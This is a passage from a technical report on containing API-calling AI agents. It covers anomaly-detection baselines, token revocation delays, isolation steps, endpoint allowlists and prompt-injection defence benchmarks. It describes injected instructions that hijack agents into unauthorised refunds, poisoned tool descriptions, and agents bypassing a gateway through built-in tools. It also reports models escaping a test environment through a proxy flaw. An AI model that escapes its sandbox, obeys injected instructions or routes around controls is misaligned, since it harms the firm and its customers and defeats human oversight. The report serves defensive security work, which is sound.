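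Statistical theory doesn't guarantee such a rate. One rule in Denning's model raises an alarm when a measurement lies too many standard deviations from its mean. If the measurement follows a perfect bell curve, harmless sessions fall more than four standard deviations from the mean about 0.006% of the time, which is almost exactly the rate the firm needs. If its distribution is unknown, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that the rate is at most 6.25%. API traffic comes in bursts, so the firm shouldn't rely on the bell curve and has to measure the rate on its own traffic.

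Measuring a detector's false positive rate takes a lot of data. If a detector flags none of 260 harmless sessions, the number in Li and colleagues' benchmark, its actual false positive rate could still be just over 1%, at 95% confidence. To demonstrate a rate of 1 in 15,000, the firm would need about 45,000 sessions that it knows to be harmless, without one false alarm.

The number of false alarms also depends on what the detector scores. If each of the 10,000 daily sessions contains 20 calls and the detector scores every call separately, a false positive rate of 1% produces 2,000 false alarms a day. Suppose 40 agents share these sessions and a thief steals one agent's token each month. At the same rate, scoring every session produces about 3,000 false alarms a month, while scoring each agent once a day produces 12. With a recall of 67%, about 5% of the alerts from daily scoring are correct.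 Daily scoring suits stolen tokens because a thief tends to use one many times. But the alarm may come after the theft is over, and a single injected refund would go unnoticed in the day's total.

Another option is to require two signals before raising an alarm. If two detectors each have a recall of 67% and a false positive rate of 1%, and their errors are independent, both flag an attack 45% of the time and a harmless session only 0.01% of the time. Precision rises from 0.7% to about 31%, but recall falls by a third. In practice the errors are often related. The family with five accounts, for example, produces an unusual order and an unusual volume at once, so both detectors wrongly flag it.

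The firm can also change how it responds to alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise between acting on every alarm, which is costly, and ignoring them all. Waiting is riskier with an agent than with a person, because an agent can make many more calls during the wait.

### Agents compared with people

An agent is in some ways easier to baseline than a person. *Fortifying the Agentic Web* (2025) argues that programmed objectives and constraints make agents more predictable in some respects, although legitimate adaptation is hard to distinguish from compromise. The support agent has one narrow job and doesn't take holidays or change departments. The gateway also logs every call it makes, with the arguments, whereas an employee who reads a customer record and then makes a phone call leaves a far less complete trail.

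An agent may do the same task differently each time. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models on 200 questions and found 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions per ten runs on identical inputs. Those agents mostly searched for text. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, tested six models with structured tools such as calendars and email, running each of 19 tasks ten times per model. On a scale where 1 means identical, the runs scored 0.87 for the order of tools and 0.69 for their arguments. When the tasks were deliberately vague, the scores fell to 0.79 and 0.52. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent.

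These results suggest building a baseline on call order rather than on exact arguments. Yagubyan also found that runs with varied arguments were about as likely to succeed, while runs with varied tool order failed more often. But some attacks change only the arguments. A hijacked agent that refunds the wrong order uses the right tools in the right sequence, so the evidence is in the arguments, which vary most even in normal runs.

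Liu and colleagues' detector learns which tools can be called in either order. If the clinic's agent called orthopaedics before psychiatry in some past runs and after it in others, the detector accepts both orders.

Another problem is that an agent's behaviour can change overnight, when a developer edits its prompt or the provider updates the model. The firm may not know about an update, since providers can change a hosted model without changing its API endpoint (*Test Before You Deploy*, 2026). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart and under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. That study measured conversations, so it is only indirect evidence that patterns of API calls also shift.

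*Recursive Governance* (2026) says that a baseline from the old model can set off false alarms or give the firm a false sense of coverage. It proposes suspending the agent whenever the model version changes, discarding the baseline, and building and validating a new one before the agent returns. The shop would have no support agent until the new baseline was ready, though it could gather the data by running the new model on old tickets first. Li and colleagues fix the versions of the model and prompts inside their detector and run regression tests before changing either. A firm could do the same for the agents it monitors, if the provider lets it choose when to update.

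Ordinary business changes can also increase false alarms. When Canale simulated a product launch, a reorganisation and a holiday, the baselines' false alarms rose from 317 to 393 a day, while those of a system that combined several signals before raising an alarm rose from 30 to 35. A baseline that updates itself needs less maintenance, but Axelsson noted that it may gradually learn to treat an intruder's activity as normal.

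Many agent sessions are also too short to establish a baseline of normal behavior. Shavit's per-session baseline begins scoring at the twentieth call, so it covered 61% of calls in sessions of about 51 calls but 10% in sessions of about 20. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) found detection hardest on a dataset whose typical session had two or three calls.

Anomaly detection could use a baseline kept across sessions, but *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that current agent frameworks don't provide for one. A gateway could keep it, because the gateway stays in place while agents come and go. The Coalition for Secure AI advises giving each agent a short-lived, unique identity, which makes a stolen credential less useful but also means that every agent starts without a history. The gateway would therefore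 need a second, lasting label for the agent's job, such as "support agent, refunds", and would compare each new agent with earlier ones that did the same work.

### How endpoint limits help detection

Tight permissions make normal behaviour much easier to describe. With three endpoints, the support agent has nine possible steps from one call to the next. An agent with 100 endpoints has 10,000. A day's log might be enough to estimate the probability of each of the nine steps, but most of the 10,000 would appear rarely or never, so the detector couldn't tell a rare legitimate step from a malicious one.

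Refused calls are also useful evidence. If a request to export the customer list carries the support agent's token, the policy engine denies it, and the security team gets a warning without needing a baseline of the agent's normal behavior. The request doesn't prove an attack, since models sometimes pick the wrong tool, but an agent with a narrow job should rarely make one like it. The team can investigate knowing that the export did not go through.

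Limits can also use information that a baseline lacks. Shavit had a language model predict from the user's request which tools and arguments the task would need, before the agent read anything an attacker might have written. At a false positive rate of 5%, checking calls against these limits caught 76% of the malicious calls from hijacked agents, while the behavioural detectors caught 7% to 12%. The limits did not help when another person took over the session, because that person's requests defined a new task and every call fitted it. The behavioural detectors did slightly better in that case. A firm that worries about both stolen tokens and prompt injection therefore has reason to use both methods.

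Tighter limits also block attacks that would have been easy to detect, such as bulk exports and calls to unfamiliar endpoints. The remaining attacks look more like the agent's ordinary work, so the detector may catch a smaller share of them even as total damage falls.

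## Theory: how isolation works and how much an agent can do before it takes effect

Attacks that resemble an agent's ordinary work take longer to detect, and the API calls continue in the meantime. The damage depends on how long the calls continue and whether the security team's response stops everything the agent has started.

The online shop can restrain its support agent in at least eight ways, from slowing it down to stopping its program.

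| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle | Calls above a lower rate | The same kinds of call, more slowly |
| Require human approval | Refunds that nobody has approved | Reading customer records, and refunds that a hurried person approves |
| Cut to read-only | All new refunds | Reading customer records |
| Deny at the gateway | Every call through the gateway | Calls by any other route, and jobs that other systems have accepted |
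| Revoke tokens | Calls with those tokens, once each service knows | The agent's other credentials, and accepted jobs |
| Disable the identity | New logins and new tokens | Tokens already issued, where services don't check again |
| Close network routes | Traffic from the agent's machine | A thief's calls from elsewhere, and accepted jobs |
| Stop the process | The agent's own program | Valid credentials, other agents it has given work to, and accepted jobs |

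The most severe measure isn't always the most effective. If a thief has copied the agent's token and is using it from another machine, stopping the agent's process shuts down customer support but doesn't stop the thief. A gateway rule that blocks the token would stop both the thief and the agent. If the agent has only misread the returns policy, blocking refunds may be enough, and the agent can keep answering questions about deliveries.

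*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends reducing an agent's freedom when it behaves suspiciously. The firm pauses the tools that make changes or switches them to a dry run, which simulates each action instead of carrying it out. It also requires human approval, revokes short-lived credentials and restricts outgoing traffic, but keeps the session's state for investigators. A dry run lets the team see what the agent would have done next.

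### Work that outlives the agent

Suppose the shop's refund system collects refunds during the day and pays them out at midnight. The security team stops the agent at 11 p.m. and revokes its token. The refunds still go out, because the refund system checked the token when it accepted them and doesn't check again.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a similar case. A controller receives confirmation that a task is cancelled, revokes the agent's token and sees its process exit. But a queue has already accepted a message from the agent, and a worker on another machine acts on it. MCP and A2A, a protocol through which agents pass tasks to one another, both treat cancellation as a request, so an acknowledgement does not prove that the work has stopped. Other credentials that the agent obtained with the token may also remain valid after it is revoked.

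Zhu and Wang's remedy is a "fence" at every system that can carry out an action. Once the fence is up, the system accepts nothing that depends on the withdrawn authority, and it has to account for whatever it accepted earlier. The shop would put its fence at the midnight payout, where the money leaves, because a check where refunds enter the queue would come too early.

Cutting off everything the agent has touched would be too broad, because the remote worker may also be doing a job for another agent, with separate permission. Zhu and Wang let such work continue if it can switch to an authority that does not depend on the withdrawn one.

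The protocol returns one of three results: the withdrawn authority can cause no further effects, it can still cause effects, or it is unknown which. A timeout never counts as success. The third result may be common, since an outside payment company might offer no way to inspect its queue, but it is more useful to an investigator than a false report that the effects have stopped.

### Save the evidence, then revoke

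AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, Amazon's guidance for customers who run agents in its cloud, puts the steps in this order:

1. Save a snapshot of the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations.
2. Attach a policy that denies everything to the agent's role, the identity under which it acts. The role itself stays in place for investigators.
3. Broadcast a quarantine event, so that workflows that depend on the agent switch to a safe fallback.

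The fallback relies on a circuit breaker, a rule that stops work from going to a failed component. At the shop, the fallback might send new tickets to human staff.

The snapshot comes first because isolation can destroy evidence. If the team stops the process, it may lose the only copy of the injected instruction that misled the agent. But the agent can keep working during the snapshot. If the snapshot takes 30 seconds, an agent making 5 calls a second makes another 150 calls. The shop could avoid this by having the gateway hold the agent's calls until the snapshot is complete.

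AWS also lists common mistakes. One is stopping the agent's process without revoking its credentials, so the agent regains the same identity and permissions when it restarts. Others are failing to save the agent's state and logs before quarantining it, and waiting for a person to start the quarantine, which can leave the agent running for hours. For detection, AWS warns against monitoring only infrastructure, which misses signals such as unusual API calls, and against turning on anomaly detection before establishing a baseline.

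Surapani and colleagues likewise separate revocation from deletion. In their scheme, an agent's identity is registered, active, suspended or retired, and a suspended identity keeps its audit records. A firm can therefore suspend an agent on suspicion and decide later whether to retire it.

### Why a revoked token may still work

Many access tokens are self-contained, carrying their permissions, expiry time and issuer's signature, so a service can check them without contacting the issuer. This is fast and works even when the issuer is offline, but the service cannot tell from the token alone whether the issuer has revoked it. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026), a proposal from Accenture, calls revocation extremely hard or even impossible when a service checks tokens entirely offline.

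The simplest protection is a short token lifetime. A self-contained token that lasts 15 minutes stops working within 15 minutes of revocation, provided the issuer refuses to renew it. The agent has to fetch a new token four times an hour, and if the issuer is down for longer than 15 minutes, the agent stops. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes for its own services and found they made applications less reliable without eliminating the risk.

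With introspection, a service checks with the issuer whether a token is still active. If it checks on every call, revocation takes effect almost at once. Caching the response reduces traffic, but Richer (2015) warns in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*, the standard for these queries, that a revoked token may still work until the cached response expires. Highly sensitive systems can avoid this by not caching responses.

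The extra traffic would hardly matter to the shop. In an hour, the support agent reads 40 tickets and 40 customer records and issues about 12 refunds, for a total of about 92 calls. Forty such agents would make about one introspection query a second. If each query took 20 milliseconds, a ticket with three calls would take 60 milliseconds longer, which is little compared with the several seconds the agent's model already takes between calls. The larger drawback is that no agent can work while the issuer is down.

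*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a standard way to request that an OAuth token be revoked. A program asks the issuer to cancel a token, and the issuer checks that the token belongs to that program. This works well when a user logs out, but less well for a security team, unless the gateway obtained the token and can make the request itself. The standard is generally not meant as a defence against token theft. It requires issuers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens, so a stolen access token may keep working after the refresh token has been revoked.

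*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a draft standard whose author works at the identity company Okta, would let a security tool order an issuer to revoke all of a user's tokens. The issuer's success reply means only that revocation has begun, and revoking access tokens is again optional. The issuer can send a separate message when it has finished, but doesn't have to. A firm with several gateways must also make sure that each one applies the revocation, a problem that *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) addresses.

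The remaining option is for the issuer to notify services of a revocation as it happens. The Shared Signals Framework is a standard way for companies to send each other signed messages about security events. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines the messages, such as "session revoked" and "risk level change", and includes "robotic users". The final versions of three Shared Signals specifications are dated 2 September 2025, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals Working Group* page.

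These messages don't always arrive immediately. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, July 2026 draft) allows the sender to push each message or the receiver to poll for new ones, and polling is the default. A service that polls once a minute may accept a token for up to a minute after it is revoked.

Microsoft uses CAEP in Exchange, SharePoint and Teams. It aims to respond in near real time but warns that delays can reach 15 minutes. The delay can reach a day if an administrator changes an account's group membership instead of revoking its sessions. Because Microsoft relies on CAEP messages, it lets tokens in sessions that use them last up to 28 hours, instead of the usual hour or so. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) cautions that longer lifetimes are not necessarily good. If a message never arrived,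 an agent making 5 calls a second could make 504,000 calls in 28 hours.

The table compares these options for an agent making 5 calls a second, the support agent's limit. The polling interval, the storage time and the two-second push are assumptions.

| Method | Longest delay | Calls after revocation | Cost in availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-minute self-contained token | 60 minutes | 18,000 | Few renewals, and the agent can outlast a short outage at the issuer |
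| 15-minute self-contained token | 15 minutes | 4,500 | More renewals, and less time to outlast an outage |
| Introspection on every call | Almost none | About 0 | No calls while the issuer is down |
| Introspection, answers stored for a minute | 1 minute | 300 | The agent can outlast an outage of up to a minute |
| Polling for revocations once a minute | 1 minute | 300 | A failed poll leaves the token working until it expires |
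| Pushed message | 2 seconds | 10 | A lost message leaves the token working until it expires |

Nobody can revoke AWS's temporary credentials before they expire, but AWS checks their permissions at each request, so a policy that denies everything has the same effect as revoking them (AWS, *Permissions for temporary security credentials*). The policy can apply to all of a role's credentials, existing and future (AWS, *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*), or only to those issued before a chosen time (AWS, *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*).

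The time-based cut-off suits a stolen token, because the thief's copy stops working while the real agent gets a new one. It doesn't help against a hijacked agent, which would also get a new token. In that case, the shop should deny the whole role, though this stops all 40 agents if they share it.

### Limits on calls after revocation

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) calculates how many calls an agent can make after the issuer starts to revoke its credential. Parakhin is a data engineer at Okta, which sells identity and access management software and so has a commercial interest in the question. In the formulas, v is the number of calls the agent makes per unit of time.

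| Method | Most calls after revocation begins | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed revocation | v × network delay | 500 |
| Expiry | v × token lifetime | 6,000 |
| Budget of n calls per credential | n | 50 |

With a call budget, a credential works for n calls, after which the agent must ask the issuer for a new credential. The issuer refuses if it has revoked the agent's access. The limit doesn't depend on how fast the agent works, since a faster agent only uses up its budget sooner.

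The simulated agent made 100 calls per tick, the simulator's unit of time. The network delay was 5 ticks, the token lifetime 60 ticks and the budget 50 calls. All ten runs gave identical results because the agent called at a fixed rate and the delays never varied. The simulation confirms the arithmetic (for example, 100 calls per tick × 5 ticks = 500 calls), but it does not show how revocation behaves in real systems, where messages get lost and servers fail.

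Parakhin also reports that when an anomaly triggered revocation, a call budget allowed 184 times fewer unauthorised calls than token expiry. That comparison overstates the budget's advantage, because the token lifetime was 3,000 ticks and the simulation ended after 300, so no token could expire. In a simulated bank whose agents worked much more slowly, the budget allowed about 32 unauthorised calls on average, compared with 30 for expiry and 15 for pushed revocation.

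The support agent normally makes 92 calls an hour, so a 15-minute token allows about 23 calls after revocation, fewer than a budget of 50 would. At the maximum of 5 calls a second, the same token allows 4,500. The shop could therefore set both a time limit and a call budget, and let the credential end at whichever is reached first. With a budget of 50, the agent has to renew its credential on 2% of calls, and a budget of 10 raises that to 10%.

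A budget limits the number of calls but not the harm they do. Parakhin acknowledges that an attacker could choose the n most damaging calls. If all 50 calls are refunds of $50 each, the shop loses $2,500. The limit also applies to each credential separately, so an agent with three credentials could make 150 calls. It only restricts someone who steals a credential if the gateway or the issuer counts the calls. After revocation, an agent still has the customer records it has already read, which is a reason to restrict its outgoing traffic as well.

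Delegation makes isolation harder. If the support agent gives another agent a token with narrower permissions, and services can check that token offline, revoking the first token may not affect the second. Parakhin cites *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), an OpenID Foundation white paper, which calls revocation down delegation chains "largely unsolved". Subramanian and Sengupta propose that services follow the chain back to the user and refuse the call if any party in it has lost permission. They consider the added delay acceptable in most cases.

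### The minutes before revocation

Parakhin's formulas start counting when revocation begins. By then the agent may have been misbehaving for some time, so the total has another term:

total calls = v × (time to detect + time to decide) + calls after revocation

Suppose a thief uses the support agent's token at 5 calls a second. The detector takes 10 minutes to raise an alarm, a member of staff takes 5 minutes to decide, and the token lasts 15 minutes. The thief can make up to 4,500 calls before revocation and up to 4,500 after it. That is enough to read 4,500 customer records.

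A pushed revocation that arrives in 2 seconds cuts the calls after revocation to 10 but leaves the 4,500 before it untouched. A budget of 50 gives a total of 4,550, because the issuer keeps renewing the credential until someone tells it to stop. Once the push works, all the remaining gains are in detection and decision:

- an automatic decision reduces the total from 4,510 calls to 3,010;
- detection in one minute, with a person still deciding, reduces it to 1,810;
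- both together reduce it to 310.

In the Drift theft, faster revocation would not have saved any of Cloudflare's data unless someone had noticed the intruder sooner. *This Key Will Self-Destruct* (Honea, 2026) proposes that every leaked API key be revoked or being revoked within 60 seconds, but this also depends on detection, because the 60 seconds start when somebody finds the leak.

A lower rate limit reduces the number of calls a thief can make both before and after revocation. The support agent's limit is nearly 200 times its normal pace. If the shop added a cap of 200 calls in any hour, the thief could make at most 200 calls in the half hour before the token expired, instead of 9,000. The agent could still work at twice its normal pace. If a courier lost a van full of parcels, the agent might reach the cap, and somebody would have to raise it. That seems a small inconvenience for removing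 98% of the possible calls, and the cap works even if the detector never raises an alarm.

### Isolating a working agent by mistake

Faster decisions mean more mistakes if most alarms are false. The firm with 10,000 sessions a day gets about 100 false alarms a day, or 150 for each real one. If 40 agents share those sessions and each false alarm disables one of them for 40 minutes, the firm loses about 67 agent-hours a day, or 7% of the agents' time.

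When an administrator disables an account and immediately enables it again, Microsoft says that SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise the change and Exchange 35 to 40, so forty minutes is not an extreme delay. Disabling an agent's account by mistake can therefore keep it out of its mailbox for over half an hour, even if the team reverses the change within seconds.

With 150 false alarms for each real attack, automatic isolation pays only if the harm it prevents in a real attack is more than 150 times the cost of a false isolation. If a 40-minute interruption costs the shop $100 in delayed tickets, the harm prevented has to exceed $15,000. Holding refunds for five minutes while someone checks might cost $1, which lowers the threshold to $150. Without the hold, an agent at full speed could in principle issue 1,500 refunds of $50 in those five minutes, or $75,000. The shop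 should therefore hold refunds automatically on a fairly weak signal, but disable the agent's identity only on a strong one.

Leaving every decision to a person also has drawbacks. Reviewing a hundred alarms a day at five minutes each takes more than eight hours, and somebody has to be awake at night. But people have context that the detector lacks. They may know, for instance, that the shop has just recalled a faulty headset, which would explain a burst of refunds.

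AWS favours isolating agents automatically above a chosen severity, with a manual override, and suggests that more than one person approve an agent's return. It also advises testing the whole procedure every quarter. It doesn't give a false positive rate at which automation becomes worthwhile, so each firm has to work that out from its own alarms and costs.

*Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) describes a system that tightens control in stages, giving each request a risk score that rises with the agent's recent activity. In a test with 500 financial transfers, each permissible on its own, the system let 2 through automatically, began escalating after 3 and refused requests after 11. A version that ignored the agent's history approved all 500. But a payroll agent might have a good reason to make 500 similar transfers, and the test doesn't show how the system would distinguish these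 from misuse.

An earlier version of the scoring also refused legitimate requests because harmless activity in one part of an agent's job raised its risk score in another. At the shop, reading many tickets in one morning could have stopped the agent from issuing refunds. Fernandez fixed this by counting activity separately for each combination of agent, permission and resource.

Attackers can also misuse isolation. Parecki notes that a tool able to log a user out everywhere creates a new opportunity for denial-of-service attacks, and recommends giving it credentials that can do nothing else. The same caution applies to any tool that can isolate the shop's agents.

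### When the gateway fails

If the policy engine crashes, the gateway can either fail closed, refusing every call until the engine recovers, or fail open, letting every call through unchecked. Failing closed is safer against an attacker, but the crash then stops every business operation that depends on the gateway.

Google had such a fault on 12 June 2025. A policy change triggered an error in Service Control, the system that checks API requests to Google's cloud, and requests began to fail, according to Google's incident report as quoted by Willison (2025). The outage spread to Gmail, Google Drive, Spotify and some Cloudflare services, according to TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage*. Google decided to rebuild Service Control to fail open, meaning that API requests can continue when a check breaks, according to a copy of the report published by the software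 company Ventrata.

That choice makes sense for the quota checks that failed, because an hour without them lets some customers use more than their share. But if the shop's policy engine fails open for an hour, a hijacked agent can issue a $300 refund. An attacker who knows this also has a reason to crash the engine. The shop may not notice the failure. During Google's outage, some customers' monitoring failed along with the services it covered.

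The shop can decide separately for each endpoint what happens when the engine is down. The agent could keep reading tickets under the last known rules, while refunds wait until the engine is back. Customers would get their money a little later, and the agent could still tell them where their parcels were. If the gateway itself is down, the shop doesn't have this choice, because only the gateway holds the credentials that the refund system accepts.

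Revocation needs the same decision. Parakhin points out that if an issuer waits for every agent to confirm a revocation, one offline agent can make the process hang or fail open. Expiry times and call budgets avoid this because they don't need a message to arrive. An agent that loses contact with the issuer can continue only until its time or calls run out.

Using the last known rules can be dangerous if they date from before an isolation. A gateway that restarts with an hour-old copy of the rules could readmit an agent that the team cut off 20 minutes ago. The shop should store the list of isolated agents separately, and the gateway should refuse all calls until it has loaded the current list.

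## Controlled tests of limiting agents to necessary endpoints

Endpoint limits apply from an agent's first call, because the gateway refuses any call the job doesn't need, while revocation and isolation help only after someone has noticed a problem. In tests against prompt injection, these limits stopped most attacks. In the most detailed test, every attack that still succeeded used only calls the agent was allowed to make.

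### How the limits are built

Each agent needs its own identity, because if 40 agents share one account, the gateway has to give every agent access to everything any one of them needs. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform that gives each running copy of an agent its own certificate and deletes that identity when the copy stops.

The operator then lists the methods and paths each identity may use. A path is an endpoint's address, such as /customers/17, and a method is the action requested there. GET reads the customer's record and DELETE erases it, so an allowlist that names only paths would let an agent that only needs to read the record delete it too. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also proposes that the gateway show an agent only the tools it may use. An attacker who can see what the agent sees then doesn't learn what other tools exist.

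Many API calls are safe with some arguments and harmful with others. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, gives an example from Kubernetes, which many firms use to run programs across groups of machines. Its ordinary permissions can let an agent change how many copies of a program are running, but preventing the agent from setting that number to zero requires a separate rule on the argument.

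Tokens can be narrowed too, and three OAuth standards cover different parts of this. *RFC 8707* (Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig) lets a program name the service it wants a token for, so that the token works only there. If a token works at several services, any one of them can use it to get into the others. Model Context Protocol (2026), the July revision of the MCP specification, requires clients to name the service and requires servers to check that each token was meant for them. But a token limited this way normally covers every endpoint of the service's API, so the shop would still need its allowlist.

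*RFC 9396*, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, describes an extension that can limit a token to a single transaction. An ordinary scope can express "read this person's profile" but not "transfer 45 euros to Merchant A". With the extension, a token can specify the action, the amount and the payee. The shop could issue a token that permits only one $30 refund on one order, so a thief who copied it could do nothing else with it.

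The third standard, *RFC 8693* by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how to exchange one token for another. In Podala Narasimha's design, the gateway exchanges a user's token for a narrower one that names both the user and the agent, and a tool then allows only actions that both are permitted to take. McGuinness (2026) points out in the draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications still lack a consistent way to show in a token that an agent is acting for someone.

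Budgets cap how many calls an agent makes and how much money it moves or spends in a given time. Call limits are common, but spending limits seem less mature. Benkovich and Valkov list hard spending caps among the features their platform still lacks.

The last kind of limit concerns the tools themselves. An MCP tool comes with a written description, which the model reads to decide when and how to call it. Whoever runs the tool's server can later rewrite the description and hide instructions in it. The gateway can pin the description by storing a fingerprint of the text a person approved and refusing the tool if the text changes. This doesn't detect changes to the tool's code. Kodathala (2026) recounts in *aiAuthZ* that the email package postmark-mcp had 15 clean releases before one that stole email. The firm should therefore fix the software version as well.

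### A policy for the support agent

For the online shop's support agent, the rules fit on half a page:

```
agent: support-refunds
anything not listed here: deny

allow GET  /tickets/{ticket}
allow GET  /customers/{customer}
      if this customer opened the ticket
allow POST /refunds
      if the amount is 50 USD or less
      and the order belongs to the ticket's customer

at most 5 calls a second, 200 calls an hour,
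and 600 USD of refunds an hour
```

The agent normally issues about 12 refunds an hour, so $600 is enough even if every one of them is for the full $50.

Suppose the agent requests a $30 refund for the broken headset. The policy engine finds the line for POST /refunds, checks the amount and the order, confirms that enough of the hourly budget remains, and allows the call. If the agent calls POST /exports/customers, the engine finds no matching line and denies the call without checking its arguments. The engine also denies a $300 refund, because it matches the POST /refunds line but fails the amount check.

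Kodathala's gateway follows a similar order, checking first whether the caller's role may use the tool, then the arguments, then the rate limits. It doesn't count refused calls towards the limits, so an attacker can't use them to exhaust an agent's allowance.

The policy depends on some facts that aren't in the request. The engine has to check the shop's own records to see who opened the ticket, because a hijacked agent could name any customer. Zhu and colleagues likewise require that, at the boundary between organisations that share a system, the server not rely on identifiers supplied by the caller.

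Deciding what to tell the agent after a refusal is harder. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a system that checks each tool call against a policy, returns the reason for the refusal and invites the agent to try other tools or arguments, so a harmless mistake needn't end the task. Zhu and colleagues would remove details that reveal privileged tools. At the shop, the message "refund over limit" reveals very little.

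### Keeping keys and other routes from the agent

All of this assumes that calls go through the gateway. Two further controls make that likely.

A credential broker lets an agent use a secret without holding it. The agent's request might contain the placeholder "refund-key", which the broker replaces with the real key after the policy engine allows the call. In the system Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) describe in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, the agent picks a "connector", and a trusted component outside the agent's environment adds the key only to requests for that connector's own address.

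The other control restricts the agent's network access. Podala Narasimha blocks all of the agent's outgoing traffic except to the address-lookup service, the gateway and the model's provider. The agent can reach the control interface of the cluster it runs on only through tools behind the gateway.

Without these controls, complete mediation fails because the policy covers only the calls that pass through the gateway. Kodathala saw this with two agent runtimes that still had their built-in tools switched on. The model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action, and the gateway never received a request. Progent has a similar gap when a user installs it as a proxy.

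The shop needs both the broker and the locked network. With only the broker, a hijacked agent couldn't log in to the refund system directly, but it could send customer records it had already read to an outside server. With only the locked network, the keys would still be on the agent's machine, and the agent could reveal one in a reply to a customer.

An agent restricted to a single exit can still escape if that exit has a flaw. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) reports that OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July 2026 through a flaw in the proxy that was its only way out. Podala Narasimha therefore adds a second check at the destination, where the Kubernetes control interface applies its own rules to agents even if they have a stolen token and have bypassed the gateway.

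### What the tests measured

Three of the four studies use AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. It gives an agent an everyday task, such as paying a bill, and plants an attacker's instruction in the data that the agent's tools return.

Shi and colleagues ran Progent on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and ASB, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent. GPT-4o also wrote the policy for each task and updated it as the agent worked. To simulate a careless user, the researchers approved every update that widened the agent's permissions.

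Alhindi limited which functions an agent could call, but not the arguments it could pass to them. Each agent got only the functions used in AgentDojo's solution to its task, and seL4, a small operating-system kernel, blocked the rest. The test ran AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks three times each with GPT-4o mini. In a second version, a script replaced the model and made every call the attack needed, to simulate an attacker with full control of the agent.

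Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attacks drawn from a two-week exercise in which 20 researchers had attacked live agents. Each model faced each attack five times, and Kodathala counted an attempt if the model made at least one dangerous call in those five runs. A smaller test used AgentDojo's banking tasks with two recent models, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and its main rule relied on a list of known payees.

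Kenney and colleagues, who work at Corvic AI, tested the company's product, Corvic Security Vault. They ran 16 probes from inside the vault's environment to see whether a key appeared anywhere it shouldn't, but they didn't attack an agent.

| Test | Attacks | Result | Legitimate work | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, AgentDojo | Injections in four kinds of task | Success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | About as many tasks done | Not measured |
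| Shi and colleagues, ASB | Injections in ten scenarios | Success fell from 70.3% to 3.9% | About as many tasks done | Not measured |
| Alhindi, misled model | 249 cases, three runs each | Success fell from 48% to 7% | Tasks done without an attack fell from 68% to 58% | Not measured |
| Alhindi, attacker in full control | 248 attacks that work without limits | 181 blocked (73%) | Not tested | Not measured |
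| Kodathala, 15 models | 44 attempted attacks | All 44 blocked | Not tested | At most 0.03 ms |
| Kodathala, AgentDojo banking | 20 pairs of task and injection per model | All 7 calls that served the attacker blocked | Tasks done without an attack fell from 100% to 80% | Not given separately |
| Kenney and colleagues | 16 probes, no injections | All 16 as expected | One of two connectors didn't work | Not measured |

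Kodathala's gateway blocked every attack in tests with 15 models, but the paper acknowledges that it was bound to, because its policy treated the caller as a stranger and denied strangers the tools that the attacks needed. The more useful result is that the gateway made the same decisions whichever model was behind it. Without the gateway, the models that faced all eight attacks refused between 38% and 100% of them, and Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive, refused half.

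Kodathala's gateway requires a cryptographic signature on each user message and checks the agent's calls against the permissions of the last verified sender. In nine case studies from the same exercise, the full design blocked every attack. A version that checked only arguments blocked four, because it couldn't distinguish an agent's owner from someone claiming to be the owner. Signatures don't help when the user is genuine and the injection is in a document the agent reads. In the AgentDojo test, all of the protection came from the list of payees.

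That test provides little evidence of how many attacks the gateway prevents, since none of the injections succeeded against either model even without it. The gateway did, however, block legitimate first payments to new payees. Kodathala concedes that it was a net loss on this benchmark for a model that already resists these attacks.

The 1.0% for Progent and the 7% for Alhindi's limits aren't directly comparable, because the models and tasks differ. But there is some evidence that rules on arguments help. Shi and colleagues compared Progent with an earlier defence that removes whole tools the task doesn't seem to need. The earlier defence let more attacks through and caused more legitimate tasks to fail, since it can only allow or block a whole tool.

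Their result excludes two injections that try to steer the agent towards a different, real hotel, on the grounds that Progent isn't meant to stop such attacks. Limiting an agent's calls can't do much to prevent a bad choice among permitted options.

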